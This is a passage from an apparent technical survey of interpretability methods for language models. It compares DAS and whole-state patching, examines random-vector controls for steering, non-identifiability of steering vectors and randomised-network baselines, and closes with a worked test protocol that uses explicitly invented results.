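In Tanyel and Ayvaz's experiments, CDAS removed most of the excess at the readout, where its median effect was between 0.91T and 1.06T in each model. Individual results ranged from −0.15T to 1.95T. CDAS helped less inside the network. Whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites. CDAS produced a significant effect at 3,720 of those sites, compared with 4,300 for cross-entropy.

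CDAS fails at these sites because its objective is to reproduce the source run's final output, even if the patched site contributes nothing to it. Squared error with T as the target had the same problem. With G as the target instead, the learned effects stayed close to G. But because that objective requires the effect to match G, the size of the effect is not evidence for the direction.

### The two published results again

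Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt CausalGym's maps in six models and found that essentially all of DAS's lead over whole-state patching came from DAS outscoring the whole state at the same sites. They also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and the source, which mattered on 19 of the 29 tasks. When they corrected this in five Pythia models, the score for the difference between class averages rose from a median of 58–78% of the whole-state score to 96–98%. The theory predicts this for a direction whose objective ignores the output. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole state.

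Arora and colleagues already suspected that access to the output explained much of DAS's advantage. They retrained each method to produce arbitrary words, such as "dog" instead of "he", and subtracted the score on this control task from the original score. In Pythia-6.9b, the subtraction lowered DAS's score from 9.95 to 2.48 and raised the linear probe's from 3.42 to 3.79.

Whole-state patching supports some of the conclusions drawn from DAS. In Pythia-1b, both methods show information about negation moving from "No" at the start of a sentence through later words to the main verb. But DAS also has effects of 1.1T to 1.4T at "No" in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state patching has effects of at most 0.06T. Anyone who relied on DAS alone would probably conclude that the model still uses the negation information at "No" in those layers.

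The sentiment result may not need an explanation. Tigges and colleagues patched every position of a layer, so the whole state scores exactly 100%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the code for Pythia-1.4b, they got 114.7% for the direction, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. The uncertainty is large because each model had only 22 to 28 test prompts. Across seven models the scores ranged from 79.0% to 198.8%, and none was reliably above 100% after a correction for the small sample.

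### A three-step reporting check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site, with a confidence interval. At a partial cut, also measure what the site adds when one patches it together with another region, and use the larger value.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is reliably above one, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
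3. If the learned direction has a reliable effect but the whole state does not, do not take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

In every case, they also repeat the patch with attention frozen. The whole check takes at most five patched runs for each test pair and no gradients. For the film review in Qwen2.5-0.5B, it gives these results, as multiples of T:

| Site | DAS | Whole state | DAS with attention frozen |
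|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | About 0 | 0.01 |
| Readout | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 |

The learned direction has a larger effect than the whole hidden state at every position compared except "sweet". The extra effect at "cherished" comes through attention, but at the readout it can't, because no attention layer comes after that position's edit. The small effect at "I" is not evidence that the model stores sentiment there.

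Two patches can have the same interchange accuracy despite these differences. In the "is" and "are" example, a patch that raises z to 3 and one that raises it to 9 both count as correct.

### Where the comparison can mislead

Patching a direction can legitimately have a larger effect than patching the whole hidden state. Suppose that w = (1, 1) and Δ = (1, −0.5), where the first coordinate encodes the subject's number and the second encodes some other difference between the sentences. Patching the whole state has an effect of 0.5, because the second coordinate partly cancels the first. Patching only the first coordinate has an effect of 1 and isolates number better.

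Tanyel and Ayvaz tested one version of this objection. CausalGym's agreement tasks often change the noun as well as its number, for example from "minister" to "senators", so Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that differed only in number. Cross-entropy DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task. So changes of noun do not explain the excess, although other differences might still cancel part of the whole state's effect on some tasks.

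A direction can also be misleading when its effect is no larger than that of the whole hidden state. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state. Their well-supported residual-stream direction in GPT-2, however, has a larger effect than the whole state. The check measures whether an effect is larger than the network's own, not whether the direction is the right one.

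Sometimes even the best single direction has a smaller effect than the whole hidden state. For example, if one pair has w = Δ = (1, 0) and another has w = Δ = (0, 1), the whole state has an average effect of 1, but M is half the identity, so every direction has an effect of 1/2. The twenty-name version of the name-prediction task shows a similar pattern. One-dimensional DAS reached a median of only 0.15T to 0.23T in each model, but with 16 dimensions it exceeded T in every case. A one-dimensional result below the whole-state effect therefore does not show that the objective is harmless.

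The first-order theory is accurate at the readout in most models. The main exception is Gemma-2-9B, which limits the size of its logits. Inside the network, DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The reporting check does not depend on the first-order approximation because it compares two measured effects.

The check can still miss a contribution at partial cuts. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched only the last token of each region, either alone or together with one other region. If a model uses three regions jointly, or an earlier token in a region, a site could look unused even though the model depends on it.

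## Controls for random, equivalent and chance directions

An edit that passes the comparison with the whole hidden state still needs three separate controls. They test whether any edit of the same size would have changed the output, whether many other directions would have worked equally well, and whether the method would find a working direction in any network.

### Random pushes of the same size

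The standard control for a shift αv is αr, where r is a random direction. r is a vector of d independent draws from a normal distribution, divided by its length. Both edits move every state by the same distance, so a consistent difference between their effects must come from the direction.

Interchanges and removals need more care, because the distance they move a state depends on the direction. At d = 2,048, the component of a vector along a random direction is typically about 1/45 of the vector's length. An interchange along that direction therefore moves the state only about 1/45 of the distance from base to source, and removing the component barely changes the state. Unless the researcher rescales the random edit to the size of the real one, it will look harmless just because it is small.

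*One mechanism for many mental spaces* shows why a single random direction is not enough as a control. The paper studies how models separate facts from what is true in a painting, a belief or a hypothetical. In a typical prompt, a cup is blue in reality and green in a painting. When the researchers added the difference between the average states for the two contexts at layer 34 of Qwen2.5-3B, the model's choice of colour switched in 48% of cases.

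Three random directions of the same length, tested in the same way, gave rates from 2% to 57%. With only one of them as a control, steering's 48% could have looked anywhere from 24 times as effective as a random push to less effective than one. The researchers then drew 20 random directions and tuned the strength of each with the same search used for the real vector. These scored between 16% and 58%, averaging 40%, so the real vector's 48% is no evidence that its direction matters.

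Interchanges along a trained subspace did much better on held-out prompts:

| Interchange at layer 34 of Qwen2.5-3B | Switches to the painting's colour |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 58.3% |
| Difference between averages | 58.3% |
| DAS, 1 dimension | 88.3% |
| DAS, 2 dimensions | 96.7% |
| DAS, 4, 8 or 16 dimensions | 100% |

Over three runs, one-dimensional DAS averaged 96%, compared with 59% for the difference between averages and 56% for random directions. One dimension was enough to reach 100% in Pythia-2.8b and Falcon3-3B, with one run on each model. The paper attributes the floor of about 58% to colour information leaking through whichever direction the edit uses. A run with no edit would also be useful, because the model may already name that colour in many of these cases.

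The lead over random directions is also partly built in, since DAS trains on the outcome and a random direction gets no training. Transfer is better evidence. The researchers trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of context, such as hypotheticals, and applied it unchanged to others, such as beliefs. They scored the result as

transfer index = (rate on the other context − random rate) / (rate on the training context − random rate)

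For example, if the three rates are 83%, 35% and 100%, the index is 48/65, or 0.74. The researchers decided in advance to count an index of 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism. The index was 0.73 for Qwen, 0.89 for Pythia and 0.71 for Falcon3. Random eight-dimensional subspaces switched the colour in only 28–38% of cases.

Four dimensions transferred almost as well as eight. Cutting the subspace to two dimensions lowered the index by 0.14 in Qwen and 0.22 in Pythia, but did not lower it in Falcon3. So one dimension is nearly enough to control one kind of context, but controlling all of them takes about four in Qwen and Pythia.

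The researchers also checked whether the subspace just copied the source's answer. When the source and base paintings had different colours, the patched model mostly named the base painting's colour, and it named the source painting's colour at most 13% of the time. The subspace therefore seems to select a context rather than carry a colour.

### Random vectors in language steering

The effect of a random push depends on the model and the behaviour. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, ran a principal component analysis on the states of parallel sentences and chose the component that best separated two languages. In Qwen3.5-2B, pushing English prompts along this axis at layer 18 produced text that was 99.4% Chinese characters, compared with 2.7% for a random push of equal length. In the other direction, the Chinese share was 89.0% without an edit, 86.6% after a random push and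 0.1% after a push along the axis.

Some larger Qwen models drifted noticeably towards English when pushed in random directions. Steering towards English was also easier than steering away from it in all eight English-centred settings that Srivastav compared. These models may default to English when disturbed, so a switch to English is weaker evidence that a direction has a specific effect than a switch to Chinese.

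The same problem affects removal. Removing the axis at the last layer of Qwen3.5-2B cut the Chinese share from 89.0% to 17.6%. Srivastav interprets this as a fallback to English, not as proof that the axis is necessary. Subtracting a random vector of the same size at that layer would help distinguish between the two interpretations.

Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning*, gave models worked examples in English followed by a question in another language. To steer the models, they added the average difference between the hidden states of parallel texts in the two languages to the models' hidden states. For each language, they used validation questions to choose among 96 combinations of six layers, four strengths and four sets of tokens, then scored the chosen combination on separate questions. They ran the same search for random vectors. They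 tested on MGSM, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and XNLI, which asks whether one sentence implies another.

| Test and model | No steering | Random vector | Language vector | Random vector's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 65.9% | 29% |
| XNLI, Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4% | 63.4% | 64.3% | 68% |
| XNLI, Qwen2.5-7B | 74.8% | 75.3% | 75.5% | 73% |
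| XNLI, Qwen2.5-14B | 72.7% | 73.4% | 74.7% | 33% |

On XNLI, random vectors achieved most of the gain in two of the three models, even though they all had length one and were not scaled to match the language vectors' length.

A search can make a useless vector look good on the questions used for the search. If 96 independent settings each have a 5% chance of looking good by luck, at least one will do so 99% of the time. But this luck should not carry over to new questions. Either disturbing the English examples helps a little for some general reason, or the test is too small to tell. The MGSM scores are all multiples of 1/84, which suggests that there are only 84 test questions per language.

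Kirtane and Huang give a 95% interval of 3.0 to 7.8 points, over three runs, for the gain on MGSM from steering compared with no steering. An interval for the 3.4-point lead over random vectors would be more relevant. Their best evidence that the direction matters comes from swapping vectors between languages. On MGSM, steering with the most similar language's vector reached 63.6%, while using the least similar language's vector reached 62.1%, about the same as a random vector.

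*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) steered Qwen3-4B towards or away from declining to answer questions that were ambiguous, about fictional things, or harmful. Random vectors had no effect in these experiments, but this result cannot replace a missing random control in another study.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A vector that clearly beats random ones may still be one of infinitely many that work equally well. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for small shifts. Let o(h) be the logits and let J be their Jacobian with respect to the hidden state. To first order,

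o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

Now take any vector v₀ in the null space of J, so that Jv₀ = 0, and any number β:

o(h + α(v + βv₀)) ≈ o(h) + αJv + αβJv₀ = o(h) + αJv

Every β gives a different vector with the same first-order output. For example, if J keeps the first two of three coordinates, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.41. The vectors equivalent to v form a space with as many dimensions as the null space of J.

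J differs between prompts, so v₀ has to lie in the null space of J for every prompt. If one prompt's output depends only on the first coordinate and another's only on the second, v₀ can still point along the third. A further prompt whose output depends on the third coordinate would rule that out. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that more prompts will not help because all prompts share much of their null space, but this is an assumption about the model, not part of the proof.

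Real models may have no exact null space, since the vocabulary is much larger than d and J can have rank d. But one can expect some directions to have small effects, and therefore some vectors to be nearly equivalent.

To estimate how many such directions there are, Venkatesh and Kurapath measured how the hidden states of 200 prompts vary. They found noticeable variation in at most 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and treated the rest as null space. This is a poor estimate because 200 states can vary in at most 199 dimensions in any model. Editing along a direction in which states never vary can also have a large effect, as with the dormant coordinate in Makelov and colleagues' toy network. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge not verifying that the dimensions with little variation match the null space.

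#### What the experiments support

They steered both models at a middle layer for five traits, including formality and sentiment, and scored the text with classifiers. They then added a random orthogonal vector to the steering vector v and measured Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores with and without the random vector, divided by the scores' standard deviation. The absolute value of d averaged about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen over ten random vectors per trait. Two samples of 100 texts from the same source would differ by about 0.11 on average, so the random vectors made almost no detectable difference to the scores. However, the random vectors had length one, so they would barely have changed v if v was much longer.

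Other tests were less clear. With 50 random vectors per trait, the average d exceeded their equivalence threshold of 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. In a test across kinds of prompt, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise would normally lower d by increasing the standard deviation.

They also compared v with the main direction of variation in the same states. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded 0.25. This would be striking if both vectors had strong effects, but d would also be small if neither vector changed the text much. Each vector also needs a comparison with unsteered text.

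The logits are evidence against exact equivalence. Adding an orthogonal vector of the same length as v changed the logits 54–105% as much as v had, whereas a null-space vector would not have changed them. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that this change was only 0.47 to 0.73 times as large as the change from replacing v with a random vector. But v and a random vector of the same length are nearly orthogonal, so replacing one with the other moves the state about √2 times as far as adding an orthogonal vector does. The ratio would therefore be about 0.71 even if every direction affected the logits equally, and in Qwen it was between 0.67 and 0.73.

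The experiments therefore support a weaker result than the proof. They suggest that different vectors can produce the same amount of a trait while changing the model's predictions in different ways. This still undermines the claim that a successful vector is the direction the network itself uses to represent formality. Meral and colleagues' two different fits for text rendering also support this conclusion.

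### What makes an explanation unique

One can always get a unique answer by adding a rule, such as choosing the shortest vector with a given effect under J. That vector is unique because any null-space part only adds length. In the example above, this rule picks (1, 2, 0). But the rule is a convention and gives no evidence that the network uses that vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest requiring independence between concepts, sparsity, or the same behaviour across settings, but do not test whether any of these would work.

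Richer interventions can provide real evidence. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. If B is set to zero, A alone still reproduces the output, and vice versa. So A alone, B alone, and both together all explain the behaviour. Preferring the simplest explanation rules out the one that uses both nodes, but it doesn't decide between A and B.

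If A is set to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but an explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A in the same way, so only the explanation with both nodes remains. Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly.

Even a demanding set of tests may leave several candidate explanations, in which case an honest report includes them all. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the candidate explanations could be enumerated. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Two algorithms each matched the network perfectly under interchanges, and each algorithm matched several groups of neurons. Méloux and colleagues suggest that one may have to accept several explanations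 and judge them by how well they predict and control the network.

### Structure in randomised networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes checking an interpretability method by running all of it on a network that cannot contain the mechanism in question. The check is the equivalent of a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the scans found "active" brain regions because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

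Let T be the score on the trained network, and let T₁ to T_B be the scores of the same method on B randomised copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised scores at least as high as T) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were no different from the copies, its score would be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With B copies, its chance of ranking first would be 1/(B + 1), which is 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.0099 for 100. The same formula applies to random directions. If 16–58% is the full range of the 20 draws in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, at least one draw beat the steering vector's 48%, so p is at least 2/21, or 0.095.

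The paper applies the test to linear probes, with 100 randomised copies each time:

| What the probe predicts | Model | Result against randomised copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | No layer significantly better, though all beat guessing |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | The final layers clearly better |

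A randomised network keeps much of the information in its input, so a probe can read sentiment from it even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment. In the test on places, the randomised copies kept the trained token embeddings, which already explained about 45% of the variance in location. Comparing the trained model with these copies therefore measures what the trained layers add. A probe that does no better on the trained model than on the copies may still be reading information that the model uses.

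Randomising all of a model's weights is a better control for probes and trained alignments than for steering. Sutter and colleagues used it to show that flexible alignment maps can fit even models with random weights. But a language model with random weights can't write coherent text, so a vector that steers a trained model towards French would trivially beat this control.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists alternatives that need less compute, such as randomising one block, using a partly trained checkpoint, or shuffling the labels. To shuffle the labels for a steering vector, split the prompts into two groups at random and take the difference between their average states. This difference, rescaled to the length of v, is a stricter control than an ordinary random vector because it tends to point along directions in which hidden states vary.

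### A worked protocol: is this behaviour a rank-one edit?

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to add a safety warning only to medical answers. They claim the change is a rank-one edit at layer 15, h → h + u(k·h), where k·h indicates whether the question is medical and adding u produces the warning. A fair test could go as follows.

1. **State the claim.** Name the model, layer, tokens and kinds of question, and write down which results would refute it.
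2. **Split the questions.** Use separate sets for fitting, tuning and testing. Keep all versions of a question in the same set, as Kirtane and Huang did with translations, and test on new topics and templates. Fit on pairs that differ only in whether they are medical. Itai and colleagues got larger effects from pairs that shared a template than from unrelated datasets.
3. **Tune every rival equally.** A fixed shift, a random edit and the rank-one edit should all get the same number of trials over layers and strengths.
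4. **Draw many random edits.** Both vectors need a control, so draw 99 edits with a random u and the fitted k, and 99 with a random k and the fitted u, and scale each to the same average size as the real edit. Also refit the edit after shuffling which change belongs to which question, since an unfitted edit is an easy rival. Calculate p, and resample the test questions to get an interval for the lead.
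5. **Sweep the rank.** Compare a fixed shift with edits of rank 1, 2, 4 and 8.
6. **Remove as well as add.** Add the edit to the original model and subtract it from the fine-tuned one, with random subtractions of the same size. Whole-state patching shows how much layer 15 can contribute.
7. **Measure side effects.** Check coherence, unrelated tasks and the consequences of the changed answer.

The last step can reverse a conclusion. Srivastav steered Qwen3.5-2B towards Chinese on 200 school science questions. Moderate steering produced Chinese reasoning in 98% of answers and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%, mostly because some answers lost the required format. Strong steering had a higher language score because it produced Chinese every time, but none of its answers were valid.

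An edit can also change an answer without changing the conclusions that depend on it. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* gave Qwen a rule that assigned objects to Anna or Ben by colour. Editing a subspace trained to change the reported colour changed the colour every time, but never changed which person the object was assigned to. In Falcon3, the same kind of edit changed the person in 49% of cases.

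Suppose the test on 200 medical and 200 other questions gives these invented results:

| Edit to the original model | Warnings on medical questions | Warnings on other questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 2% | 2 points |
| Full fine-tuning | 92% | 3% | 89 points |
| Fixed shift | 86% | 71% | 15 points |
| Rank one | 88% | 5% | 83 points |
| Rank four | 90% | 4% | 86 points |
| Best of the random edits | 17% | 9% | 8 points |

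The rank-one edit recovers (83 − 2)/(89 − 2), or 93%, of the gain from fine-tuning. It beats all 99 edits in each random set, so p is 0.01 for each. The fixed shift puts warnings on most answers, so reading along k matters. Rank four scores 3 points higher, but with this many questions the standard error of that difference is almost 4 points, treating the two scores as independent. Rank one may therefore be enough, though a larger test might find a small benefit from more dimensions.

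Several results would have counted against the claim. If the fixed shift had scored as well as the rank-one edit, a shift would have been enough to explain the change. If rank four had scored 86 points and rank one 40, one dimension would not have been enough. If five or more of the 99 edits with a random u had matched the real one, p would have been at least 0.06, giving little support for the choice of u. If subtracting the edit had left the fine-tuned model's warnings in place, the claim that fine-tuning works through that edit would have been false, although a rank-one edit could still produce the behaviour.
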